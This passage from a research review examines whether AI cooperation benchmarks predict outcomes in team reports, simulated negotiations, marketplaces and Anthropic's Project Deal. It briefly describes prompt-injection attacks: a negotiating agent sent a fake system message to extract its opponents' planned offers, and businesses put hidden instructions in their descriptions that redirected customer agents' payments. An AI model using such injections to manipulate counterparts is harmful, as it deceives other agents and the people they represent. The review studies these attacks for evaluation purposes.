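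The caution is right, and it weakens the abstract's claim more than the paper acknowledges. If unmeasured capability could explain the association, the association can't show that cooperative disposition is distinct from capability. Unless credited to someone, the other objections below are this report's inferences from the paper's published rules, equations and tables.

### What some of the scores mean

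In the O-ring game, workers withdraw units from a pool of 200 to put into production, and pay one point for each unit. A team's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, times the product of its five members' qualities, where quality is a worker's withdrawal divided by 10. If both teams produce at least 50, the ten workers share a reward of 200 points. When all ten withdraw the same amount, the results are:

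| Each worker withdraws | Output per team | Payoff per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best choice for the group is 6, and Kumar and colleagues list it as such. Withdrawing less than 6 ruins the project, while withdrawing 10 wastes four points per worker but the project still succeeds. A negative coefficient on withdrawal therefore doesn't mean that cooperative models write better reports. If most models withdrew more than 6, it would mean that those nearer the optimum tended to write better reports, and if most withdrew less, that those contributing too little did.

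Kumar and colleagues interpret this score in conflicting ways. At one point they treat low withdrawal as conserving resources. Elsewhere they describe models with high withdrawal as disengaged, as though "withdraw" meant pulling out of the joint work, but in this game a worker contributes by withdrawing. In the abstract, they write that models that invest in this kind of team production do better, which is the opposite of what April's negative coefficients show. Each model's distance from 6 would have been a clearer measure, and their separate analysis of behaviour in the games already uses distance from the group optimum.

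The two shared-pool coefficients are also hard to interpret. The grade runs from 0 to 1, so with a coefficient of 0.827, raising a model's score by two standard deviations, with everything else unchanged, would add more than the grade's entire range. The estimate makes sense only in combination with the coefficient of −0.632 for almost the same game with punishment. A model one standard deviation above average in both games would gain only 0.195.

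Kumar and colleagues interpret this pair as sensitivity to punishment. In their view, models that cut back when others can punish them write better reports than models that keep taking. The arithmetic allows this, but the two scores are probably strongly correlated, and estimating the effect of a small difference between them from 34 models is unreliable. The difference may reflect comprehension, since the small models failed to notice that a new rule had changed the best strategy.

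### Counting conditions as if they were models

The analysis has thousands of observations but only 41 models, and each model contributes a single set of game scores. Statisticians usually handle this by giving each model its own term in the equation. The term captures whatever makes that model's reports better or worse than the predictors suggest, such as being unusually good at writing Python. The outcome equation that Kumar and colleagues print doesn't have one:

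grade = constant + game scores + conditions + capability controls + random error

In the equation, the random error is independent for each condition. A model that writes good code for reasons unrelated to the games does so in all its conditions, but the equation counts each good report as separate evidence. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much wider the intervals should be. When a predictor doesn't vary within a model, the variance of its coefficient grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conditions per model and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that a model's conditions have in common. April's data have about 43 conditions per model. If ρ were 0.2, which is a guess, the factor would be 1 + 42 × 0.2 = 9.4, and the intervals would be about three times as wide.

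| Weakest-link effort and... | Published interval | Interval if ρ were 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.036 to 0.060 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Quality | 0.060 to 0.122 | −0.004 to 0.19 |
| Completeness | 0.079 to 0.218 | −0.06 to 0.36 |

With this correction, the weakest-link result would still hold for accuracy, but not clearly for the other two grades. A smaller ρ would be more favorable to the result, but the true value could also be larger.

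Eleven predictors that describe the model (six games and five capability controls in the revision) are also a lot for only 41 models. After adjusting for the five controls, six columns of random numbers would on average account for about 17% of the remaining variation in the models' average grades. The 41 models are not independent either, since ten belong to the Qwen3 family and some entries are the same model with its thinking mode switched on or off.

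The conditions are also spread unevenly across the models. One small Granite model has 179 and the largest Gemma 4 model has 6. Five of the newer and more capable models (two from Gemma 4, two from Qwen3.6, and Nemotron 3 Nano) contribute 51 conditions, or between 1% and 2% of the data. The results therefore mostly describe small models. None of the 41 models is a closed commercial model of the kind many firms would choose between.

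### How much the games add

Kumar and colleagues report the overall R² for the games, capability controls and conditions together, but not the R² without the games, so readers can't tell from the paper how much the games improve the prediction. The coefficients don't show this either, because a predictor can have a clearly nonzero coefficient and still improve the prediction very little.

The way they estimate the game scores makes this harder to judge. Every game average has some sampling error, so the analysis treats a model's true score as unknown and estimates it together with the rest of the equation. The report grades therefore help determine the game scores meant to predict them. Kumar and colleagues list this as an advantage because it makes the estimates more coherent, and for some purposes it is, but it can also make the prediction look better than it is. With a coefficient of 0.827,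 shifting a model's shared-pool score by 0.1 standard deviations changes its predicted quality by 0.08, nearly as much as the typical unexplained error of 0.10. Some game averages are uncertain by up to 0.35 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 is well within the uncertainty of those averages.

The revision compares the overall fit of this joint method with that of a two-stage method, in which the researchers fix the game scores first. This check is useful, but it doesn't separate the games' contribution from the controls'. A buyer considering a new model would have its game scores and benchmark results but no reports. To imitate this situation, a researcher could leave out one family of models at a time and predict its grades from the others, once with the game scores and once without them.

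### Capability controls that miss part of capability

The benchmark scores used as controls are uneven. The researchers collected them from technical reports and model pages, and ran the missing tests themselves. gpt-oss-20b scores 30.1 on IFEval, far below the 54.5 of Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a thirty-fifth of its size. Qwen3.5-35B scores 73.0 on MATH-500, below the 87.4 of the older, smaller Qwen3-8B. These differences may reflect how people ran the tests more than how capable the models are. Writing the reports also requires working code and correct use of tools, which none of the benchmarks directly test.

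Westfall and Yarkoni explain that two noisy measures of the same thing can each predict an outcome even when the analysis holds the other constant. A researcher who sees this result may conclude that they measure different things. In one of their examples, both measures have a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider good, and the single quality behind them correlates 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, the researcher would wrongly conclude more than 65% of the time that there were two separate qualities.

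Reporting estimates with intervals, as Kumar and colleagues do, doesn't avoid the problem. In another example from Westfall and Yarkoni, the new measure contributes almost nothing, with a true partial correlation of 0.01. With 100 cases and measures of low reliability, the estimates average 0.22, and 95% fall between 0.02 and 0.40. A typical study's interval would therefore exclude the true value. Westfall and Yarkoni add that Bayesian methods have the same weakness unless they account for measurement error.

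Kumar and colleagues use a Bayesian method that accounts for measurement error in the game scores but treats the benchmark scores as perfect measures of capability. Correcting only the game scores can bias the results more than correcting neither. In an invented case, true capability correlates 0.75 with report quality, and a benchmark correlates 0.8 with true capability. A game score correlates 0.7 with true capability once sampling error is removed, and has no other connection with the reports, so its coefficient should be zero. The coefficient is about 0.28 if the researcher corrects for error only in the game score, and about 0.19 if the researcher corrects neither score and the game score is as noisy as the benchmark. The correction raises the coefficient because it makes the game score a better measure of the capability that the benchmark missed.

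The remedy is to model the error in the controls too. Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrate the difference this can make, using data from 604 people who filled in two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's measure of extraversion seemed to predict many behaviours independently of the other. Once the analysis allowed for measurement error in both, they almost never did. For the AI models, a researcher could treat IFEval, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 as three imperfect measures of one underlying capability. A simpler option is to assume various levels of reliability for the benchmarks and find the level at which the games stop predicting team performance.

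The negative coefficients on MMLU-Pro are another reason to doubt that the controls worked as intended. Taken literally, they mean that a model with more knowledge writes worse reports than one that knows less but follows instructions equally well and plays the games the same way. Kumar and colleagues suspect suppression, which is plausible because MMLU-Pro overlaps with model size and the game scores. But if the capability measures and the game scores overlap enough to change the sign of the MMLU-Pro coefficients, the coefficients on the game scores don't give a clean estimate of cooperation either.

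### Whether the reports needed cooperation

Even if the games predicted the grades perfectly, the grades might not reflect teamwork. Kumar and colleagues report no solo baseline, in which one agent does all four teams' work with the same budget. Such runs would cost little and would let researchers separate task skill from teamwork, as Davidson and colleagues tried to do with mazes. Increasing the teams from two agents to three made no clear difference to any of the grades.

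The shared budget, which was meant to make cooperation matter, seems to have rarely run short. At the study's prices ($0.0005 per thousand input tokens and $0.003 per thousand output tokens), a run with the median token counts costs about 15 cents, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. Only two of the 41 models, which contributed 25 conditions, averaged more than that per run. Some runs were longer than average, and a few other models would often have triggered the warning to be brief. Still, in the April analysis the size of the budget had no clear effect on any grade, although the largest budget was 20 times the smallest. If there was usually enough money for everyone, an agent that used a lot did no harm to the others. This would also explain why models that took more from the shared pool wrote more complete reports.

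The agents depended on one another's work, since the writing team couldn't run code and had to rely on files the others had saved. They interacted mostly by writing and reading these files, and relatively rarely sent direct messages or asked for more work. Kumar and colleagues also counted cooperative and self-interested words in the team discussions, and found no significant link between these counts and how close a model came to the group optimum in the games. The counts therefore give no evidence that the games measure a disposition that carries over into teamwork, though Kumar and colleagues warn that word counts may miss subtler differences.

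Theory-of-mind prompting offers a better test of cause, because it changes an agent's behaviour without changing the model. It moved models closer to the group optimum in the games, but had no clear effect on the April report grades. In the revision, a comparison of 1,159 runs matched on everything else showed no significant change in how files passed between teams. The prompt may have less influence during a long technical task, so these results don't rule out a causal effect, but they are the only experimental evidence in the study and they weigh against one.

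In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) changed agents' agreeableness through their prompts. This made little difference to the milestones that teams reached in coding tasks, but it mattered in open-ended collaboration and bargaining. A report that passes from team to team in a fixed order is more like the coding tasks, so it may be a poor way to detect the benefits of cooperation.

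The reports are also only a proxy for real-world outcomes. They come from a separate task with separate grading, which improves on comparing one game with another. But the researchers made up the datasets, chose the budgets and arranged the teams, and no scientist had asked for the results or relied on them afterwards. Experts' grades on fifty reports help to show that the AI judge applies the rubric much as a person would. Nobody has yet tested whether a high grade predicts that a research group would use the report, or would want the same agents for its next project.

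## Simulated negotiations and marketplaces

A negotiation should reveal cooperation better than a report passed from team to team, because a deal requires both sides to agree. In a simulation, researchers also decide what each side wants, so they can calculate the joint surplus exactly. In a real market, people rarely reveal the worst price they would have accepted. Two large simulations from 2025 measured outcomes of this kind, one in a negotiating competition and the other in a marketplace of customers, restaurants and contractors.

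### One model, hundreds of prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions (prompts) for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another. The competition attracted 278 people from more than 40 countries. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role. Each final-round exercise therefore had 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations, and the whole competition had 180,098.

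The chair and table negotiations were about price alone, so whatever one side gained, the other lost. The two contracts covered several issues, some more important to one side and some to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant might accept a higher rent in return for an earlier moving date.

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on four things:

- value claimed: how far the price beat the agent's best alternative elsewhere, or, for contracts, how many points the agent earned (up to 3,500)
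- value created: both sides' points added together (contracts only)
- subjective value: the counterpart's rating of the outcome, the fairness, the process and the relationship
- efficiency: how few messages the agent needed

If the two sides failed to agree, each got nothing in a price negotiation and 500 points in a contract negotiation.

The researchers got the predictors by having another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher independently rated a random fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was good (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

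All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which held the model's general capability constant. This is more convincing than adjusting for capability afterwards with imperfect benchmark scores, as Kumar and colleagues had to do. Because the format was round-robin, no agent could do well just by drawing easy opponents.

But it also means that the study tested only one model. Warmth came from the prompt, while a buyer choosing between models wants to know about the models' own tendencies. The researchers even tried to suppress those tendencies by starting every agent's instructions with an order to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. This was sensible for a contest between prompt writers, but a cooperation benchmark tries to measure those tendencies.

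Using one model doesn't hold skill completely constant either. The prompt that earned the most points in the contract negotiations included instructions to reason step by step before starting about the agent's priorities, its acceptable price range and what the other side probably wanted. NegoMate, the competition's overall winner, also used this technique, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Such instructions can make the same model a better negotiator whether or not it is friendly. The main analysis predicts each outcome from warmth and dominance alone, so if careful prompt writers also tended to write warm prompts, it would attribute some of the benefit of their care to warmth.

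### Why the warm agents did better

Warm agents did better on most of the measures, but the pattern changed when the researchers looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Unclear |
| Own gain, all negotiations | More points and more value claimed | More value claimed |
| Own gain, deals only | Fewer points | More points and more value claimed |
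| Value created, all negotiations | More | No significant effect |
| Value created, deals only | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Counterpart's rating | Higher | No significant effect |

Whether dominant agents reached fewer deals is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. In some places it says they did, and in another it says dominance had no significant effect on anything except value claimed. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

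Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents succeeded by avoiding breakdowns but didn't get better terms when they reached a deal. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics with no regard for fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied.

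The published averages suggest that the value-created score mostly measured how often agents reached a deal. In the employment negotiation, agents reached a deal 69% of the time, and the two sides together earned 3,267 points on average. They earned a combined 1,000 points when they failed to agree, so the average deal must have been worth about 4,285. If every deal had been worth exactly that, the agent with the lowest deal rate (44%) would have averaged about 2,450 points and the agent with the highest (84%) about 3,760. The actual lowest and highest averages were 2,457 and 3,772. The same calculation for the rental negotiation matches nearly as closely. This makes it unlikely that some agents were much better than others at finding good trades, though it isn't proof, because the agents with the lowest and highest averages might not be the ones with the lowest and highest deal rates.

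The result therefore depends heavily on the researchers' choice to give agents 500 points when they failed to agree. An average employment deal gave each side about 2,140 points, so each extra deal was worth roughly 1,640 points to an agent. If agents had received 2,000 points for failing to agree, an extra deal would have been worth only about 140. Assuming the agents didn't change their behaviour, the warm ones might then have finished behind the others, because they earned less per deal.

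The ratings by counterparts are a useful addition because a partner's satisfaction may predict whether the partner would come back. But the raters were also AI agents, filling in a questionnaire designed for people. To check the method, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI agent read transcripts of negotiations involving people and estimate how those people had rated the experience. The estimates correlated 0.58 with the real ratings, accounting for about a third of the variation. That agent had no negotiating strategy of its own, unlike the raters in the competition, which had instructions from people trying to win.

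The ratings do add information beyond profit. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, which means inserting text into a message so that the other model treats it as an instruction. It sent what looked like a system message asking the other agent to list its planned offers in order, and promised that nobody would see the answer. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of all agents.

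Competitors seem to have expected tougher negotiating to work better. The 157 people who entered both rounds wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant after the first round's results came back.

### A market for tacos and building work

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared different models, which the competition could not do. Its simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, has customer agents and business agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. All the customers, menus, services and prices are synthetic.

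A purchase works like this:

1. The customer agent receives a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from somewhere with outdoor seating and live music.
2. It searches and gets back a list of business names and descriptions.
3. It messages as many businesses as it likes, to ask about prices and amenities.
4. Business agents reply, and can send a formal proposal listing items, quantities and prices.
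5. The customer agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The business agents don't know what customers want or can afford, and the customer agents don't know which businesses can meet the request. Both have to find out by talking. After each purchase, the customer's utility is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $15 on average, a complete order at $14 gives the customer a utility of $30 − $14 = $16. If the customer asked for live music, a $12 order from a restaurant without it has a fit of 0 and a utility of −$12. The main result, consumer welfare, is the sum of these utilities.

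Consumer welfare leaves out what the businesses gain, so it isn't joint surplus. If a customer agent finds the same complete order for $13 instead of $14, welfare rises by a dollar, but the restaurant receives a dollar less. Adding the restaurant's revenue cancels the price and leaves value × fit. The simulation gives businesses no costs, so by this measure the joint surplus depends only on whether customers got everything they asked for. Bansal and colleagues could have reported this number separately. Without it, a model can raise its welfare score through better matches, which increase the joint surplus, or through lower prices, which only move money from businesses to customers.

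The researchers ran the market with nine models from four developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, and two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba. They compared the results with the best possible outcome and with simple rules that involve no conversation, such as picking the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes. With ordinary search, the closed commercial models beat the cheapest-restaurant rule, which ignores amenities. When the software gave the customer agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible outcome.

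The ideal-search condition partly serves as a solo baseline, because it removes the part of the job that one agent does alone. The agents still have to ask the right questions and choose well, but it's doubtful that this requires much cooperation. Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to agents' mistakes rather than conflicting interests, and the larger Qwen3 model's failures fit that description. The model quit before paying, criticised its own actions while carrying them out, and bought things without clear criteria. A good measure of general capability should predict failures like these.

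### More choice, worse results

Customer agents did worse when the search gave them more options. With 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare in the restaurant market fell by:

| Model | Fall in consumer welfare |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

GPT-4o is the oldest of the three models and had the smallest loss, so general capability alone doesn't explain the losses. The GPT-5 figure is probably weak evidence of how the model performs at full strength, because it was run with minimal reasoning.

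Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them but didn't get better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which quickly reply with poor offers, and that the agents accept one of these offers too soon.

Businesses could also easily fool GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model by adding fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their own descriptions. Prompt injection often sent all of these models' payments to the dishonest business. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. This complicates the use of market results as a criterion for cooperation, because a model that trusts its partners might do well in a cooperation benchmark but lose money in a market with a few dishonest businesses. Researchers would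 then see a weak or negative correlation between benchmark scores and market results, and to interpret it they would need to know how many dishonest businesses the market contained.

### Sales as a measure of speed

The strongest bias in the study was the customer agents' tendency to accept the first offer. They chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. According to the abstract, this amounts to a 10 to 30 times advantage for response speed over quality.

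The figure is rough. When buying from contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Where the third proposal was never chosen, the ratio has no finite value. The percentages also compare early offers with late ones, not fast, poor offers with slow, good ones. In a related test of whether agents prefer the business that the search lists first, the businesses were identical. If the proposals were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The losses with longer search results are better, though indirect, evidence that haste does harm.

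Despite these doubts, the bias would cause serious criterion contamination if researchers used sales to judge business agents. Suppose two businesses make identical offers to the same customers. The first replies sooner 80% of the time, and customers take the earlier offer 90% of the time. The first business then makes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the sales, nearly three times as many as the second. A researcher who knew only the sales figures might conclude that the first business's model was much better at working with customers.

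Collecting more sales wouldn't fix this, because the faster business would still be faster. Reply time also depends on things other than the model, such as the firm's servers. Where it does depend on the model, it could distort the comparison with general capability, since models that reason at length usually take longer to answer. A researcher could avoid most of the problem by holding back all the proposals until every business had replied, then showing them to the customer agent in random order.

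A customer agent that pays before comparing offers serves its principal badly, so a good measure of its performance should count the same bias against it. The bias distorts the outcome only for the businesses, whose sales depend on how hastily their customers buy.

Real businesses would probably adapt to such customers. *Agentic markets* argues that when entering a market is cheap, sellers may flood it with low-quality products to sell to agents that settle for the first acceptable offer. Bansal and colleagues kept their market static, with no learning from one purchase to the next, so it can't show how bad this would get.

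### Stronger agents and different principals

An agent's earnings in a negotiation depend partly on how capable its opponent is. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buyer and seller agents bargain over the prices of real consumer products, though nobody bought anything. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

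That 2% only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If general capability already predicts who gets the better price, a cooperation score is more likely to help predict whether deals happen and whether they leave both sides better off.

Deals don't always create value. In one example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to get an iPhone for $500, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. A study that counted deals would record this as a success. If the phone was worth only $500 to the buyer and the seller could have sold it elsewhere for $850, though, the deal would have destroyed $350 of value. This is a reason to be careful with deal rates, including those of the warm agents in the competition.

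*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates bargaining between firms in a supply chain and has a better way to measure outcomes. It compares the agents with a theoretical model of perfectly rational negotiators who each have private information. The model specifies when they should agree, what kind of contract they should sign and how they should divide the surplus. The comparison shows when an agent creates value, when it gives value to the other side, and when it destroys value by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. If a cooperation benchmark measures cooperation, its scores should predict how much value agents create and destroy much better than they predict who gets it.

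Even a good measure of surplus can mislead if two agents reach the same total in different ways. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, language models and a statistical model in the same bargaining task, and found that they can perform equally well while bargaining very differently. A cooperation score might predict those differences without predicting the total surplus.

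The people who instruct the agents also affect the results. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) ran an experimental marketplace in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. According to Qian and colleagues, the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites the experiment as evidence that outcomes still differ substantially depending on whom an agent represents.

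In the competition's chair negotiation, the least successful agent claimed $9.80 on average and the most successful $49.13, though both ran on GPT-4o-mini against the same opponents. If prompts alone can make that much difference, a comparison of models needs either the same instructions for every model or many different principals for each, and it needs to assign the models at random. Otherwise, experienced negotiators might favor a particular model, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's.

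### Invented preferences

The researchers who build a simulation have to decide what everything in it is worth, and their decisions can change which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues set the value of a complete order at twice the average price. In an invented example, the requested items cost $10 on average. Model A gets complete orders more often, and model B pays less:

| | Complete orders | Average price paid | Utility if value is 1.5 × average price | 2 × average price | 3 × average price |
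|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | $11 | $3.25 | $8.00 | $17.50 |
| Model B | 90% | $10 | $3.50 | $8.00 | $17.00 |

The models tie at twice the average price, B wins at 1.5 times, and A wins at three times. A study that compared cooperation scores with consumer welfare could therefore get a different correlation by changing this multiplier, even if the agents behaved identically.

The formula also treats some orders as worthless that real customers would still value, such as a dinner without the live music they wanted. Real customers often can't say exactly what they want until they see the options, so a good agent may have to ask its principal questions, such as what they would give up to save five dollars. The simulated customer agents never have to do this, because they start with a complete description of the need and the average price of the items.

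The simulations also stop at the agreement or the payment, before a restaurant can get an order wrong, a landlord can delay a repair, or a customer can ask for a refund. They therefore don't test whether an agent keeps its agreements, which is one of the main things a cooperation benchmark might predict. They also leave out repeat business. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that warmth might matter more, or differently, if agents met again and remembered each other. An agent that gives up a few points to get a deal might gain a loyal partner or encourage the partner to ask for more next time.

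No published simulation seems to have tested whether models' scores on a separate cooperation benchmark predict their results in the market. *PieArena*, a 2026 benchmark based on business school negotiation exercises, comes close in some respects. It has models negotiate with copies of themselves, with other models and with people. But it bases its ranking on the payoffs in those negotiations, so a researcher could use it for either the score or the outcome and would need another source for the other.

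Combining existing results doesn't help much either, because only two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, appear in both Magentic Marketplace and the information-sharing game of Yadav and colleagues. Sonnet 4 did far better than Gemini-2.5-Flash in normal play of the game, but Gemini-2.5-Flash was one of the two best models in the marketplace under ideal search. Microsoft has released the marketplace software, so other researchers could test whether the rankings also reverse for the other models.

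Researchers would still have to show that doing well in a simulated market predicts doing well in a real one. According to MIT Sloan, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, but neither the competition nor the marketplace study compared its results with deals like those. In the Project Deal market, AI agents at least traded real goods for people who owned them and would bear the consequences.

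## Project Deal: a market where AI agents traded real goods

For one week in December 2025, AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 people who worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Every agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The agents agreed on 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) points out that recent economic research on bargaining between AI agents has mostly used imaginary goods.

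The experiment also compared two models, using a method other researchers could reuse. But the comparison took place in copies of the market that led to no real exchanges, and its clearest results are about prices, which are a poor measure of cooperation.

### How the market worked

Before trading began, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a luckless cowboy, and the agent did. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent.

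The agents traded in a Slack channel. The software picked agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language without a fixed procedure. The people they represented couldn't step in or approve a deal. Anthropic doesn't recommend this arrangement for the real world.

Anthropic ran four separate copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings:

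| Run | Model behind each agent | Participants could watch | People exchanged the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus 4.5 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 for everyone | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. Participants saw the results of all four runs and answered a survey about them before they learned which run was real or how the runs differed.

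### The same person with two different agents

In runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku, so some people had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other. These people provide the best comparison because they had the same belongings, budget and instructions both times. Someone selling a good bicycle will probably earn more than someone selling a box of old cables, whichever model each of them gets. Comparing each person's results across the two runs removes such differences, whereas comparing all Opus users with all Haiku users would need many people before the differences evened out.

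Statisticians do this with *person fixed effects*, which give each participant a separate baseline, and then estimate how much that participant's results change when the model changes. Anthropic did the same for items, comparing the price of a particular ruby when Opus sold it with its price when Haiku did. Anthropic also assigned the models at random, so the choice of model didn't depend on anyone's negotiating skill.

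The agents in a run trade with one another, a problem the method doesn't remove. If an Opus agent buys the only bicycle, a Haiku agent can't, so the measured gap between the models can include deals that Opus users took from Haiku users.

### What the stronger model gained

The table shows the difference that Opus made compared with Haiku. The intervals are approximate and follow from the published p-values.

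| Outcome | Difference with Opus | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |
| Sale price, 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | $0.90 to $6.40 | 0.011 |
| Sale price, allowing for the buyer's model | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 | 0.030 |
| Purchase price, allowing for the seller's model | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 | 0.015 |

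The lab-grown ruby was one of the more extreme cases. Opus asked $60 for it, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

The last two estimates use all 782 deals from the four runs. Everyone had Opus in runs A and D, so those runs can't show a difference between the models, but they help establish what each item normally sold for. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a difference of $2.68 matters on a typical sale. The average participant made just under three sales and just under three purchases per run, so having Opus for all of them would have been worth about $15.

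Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the table's estimate for buyers, probably because the two groups bought different things. Anthropic acknowledges that even the table's estimates could exaggerate bargaining skill, because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

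The two extra deals per person are harder to interpret than the prices. Runs B and C had 1,150 listings in total, or about eight per seller in each run. An increase of 6.6 percentage points in the sale rate on eight items is about half a sale, so most of the extra deals were probably purchases. More purchases don't necessarily make someone better off. In run A, for example, an Opus agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

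Opus users may also have gained deals at other people's expense. If each Haiku user had missed out on two deals that nobody else made, a mixed run would have had about 36 fewer deals than an all-Opus run. The totals make this doubtful. Run A had 186 of the 782 deals, so the other three runs averaged about 199. The mixed runs could have averaged fewer deals than run A only if run D had more than 224. Opus agents probably made some of their extra deals by closing them before Haiku agents could.

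How participants told their agents to negotiate made no clear difference to sales or prices. One participant wanted a friendly agent because he would be trading with colleagues, while another wanted his to start with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and identified the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and as buyers they paid 56 cents more (p = 0.778), but neither difference was statistically significant. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant.

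The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models. People chose their own instructions, so the analysis had to compare different people with different belongings, and it can't rule out a moderate effect. Anthropic notes some tension between this result and the experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which prompts did affect how well agents performed.

### What the participants noticed

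Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. In a survey, participants ranked their results from the four runs, and 28 of them had used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run (p = 0.345). Opus users rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale than Haiku users did (p = 0.378). The average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals.

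These results leave open whether people can tell the difference. The 95% interval for the share who preferred the Opus results runs from roughly 42% to 76%, which includes the 50% expected if they were no better than the Haiku results, but also much higher shares. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. Even if 70% of people really preferred Opus, a sample this small would give a significant result only about half the time. The true effect on satisfaction could also be as large as 0.7 points.

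The fairness averages are even less informative. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average would be 4 if every deal were fair, but also if half the deals were very unfair to one party and half were equally unfair to the other. The average distance from 4 would be a better measure.

People may also have had good reasons not to care much about the model. The price difference was about $15 per person, and the runs also differed in which items people bought and sold. Someone who badly wanted a bicycle would probably rank a run where they overpaid for one above a run where they didn't get one. Participants filled in the survey before they exchanged any goods, so their answers reflect what they expected from the goods rather than what they thought after receiving them.

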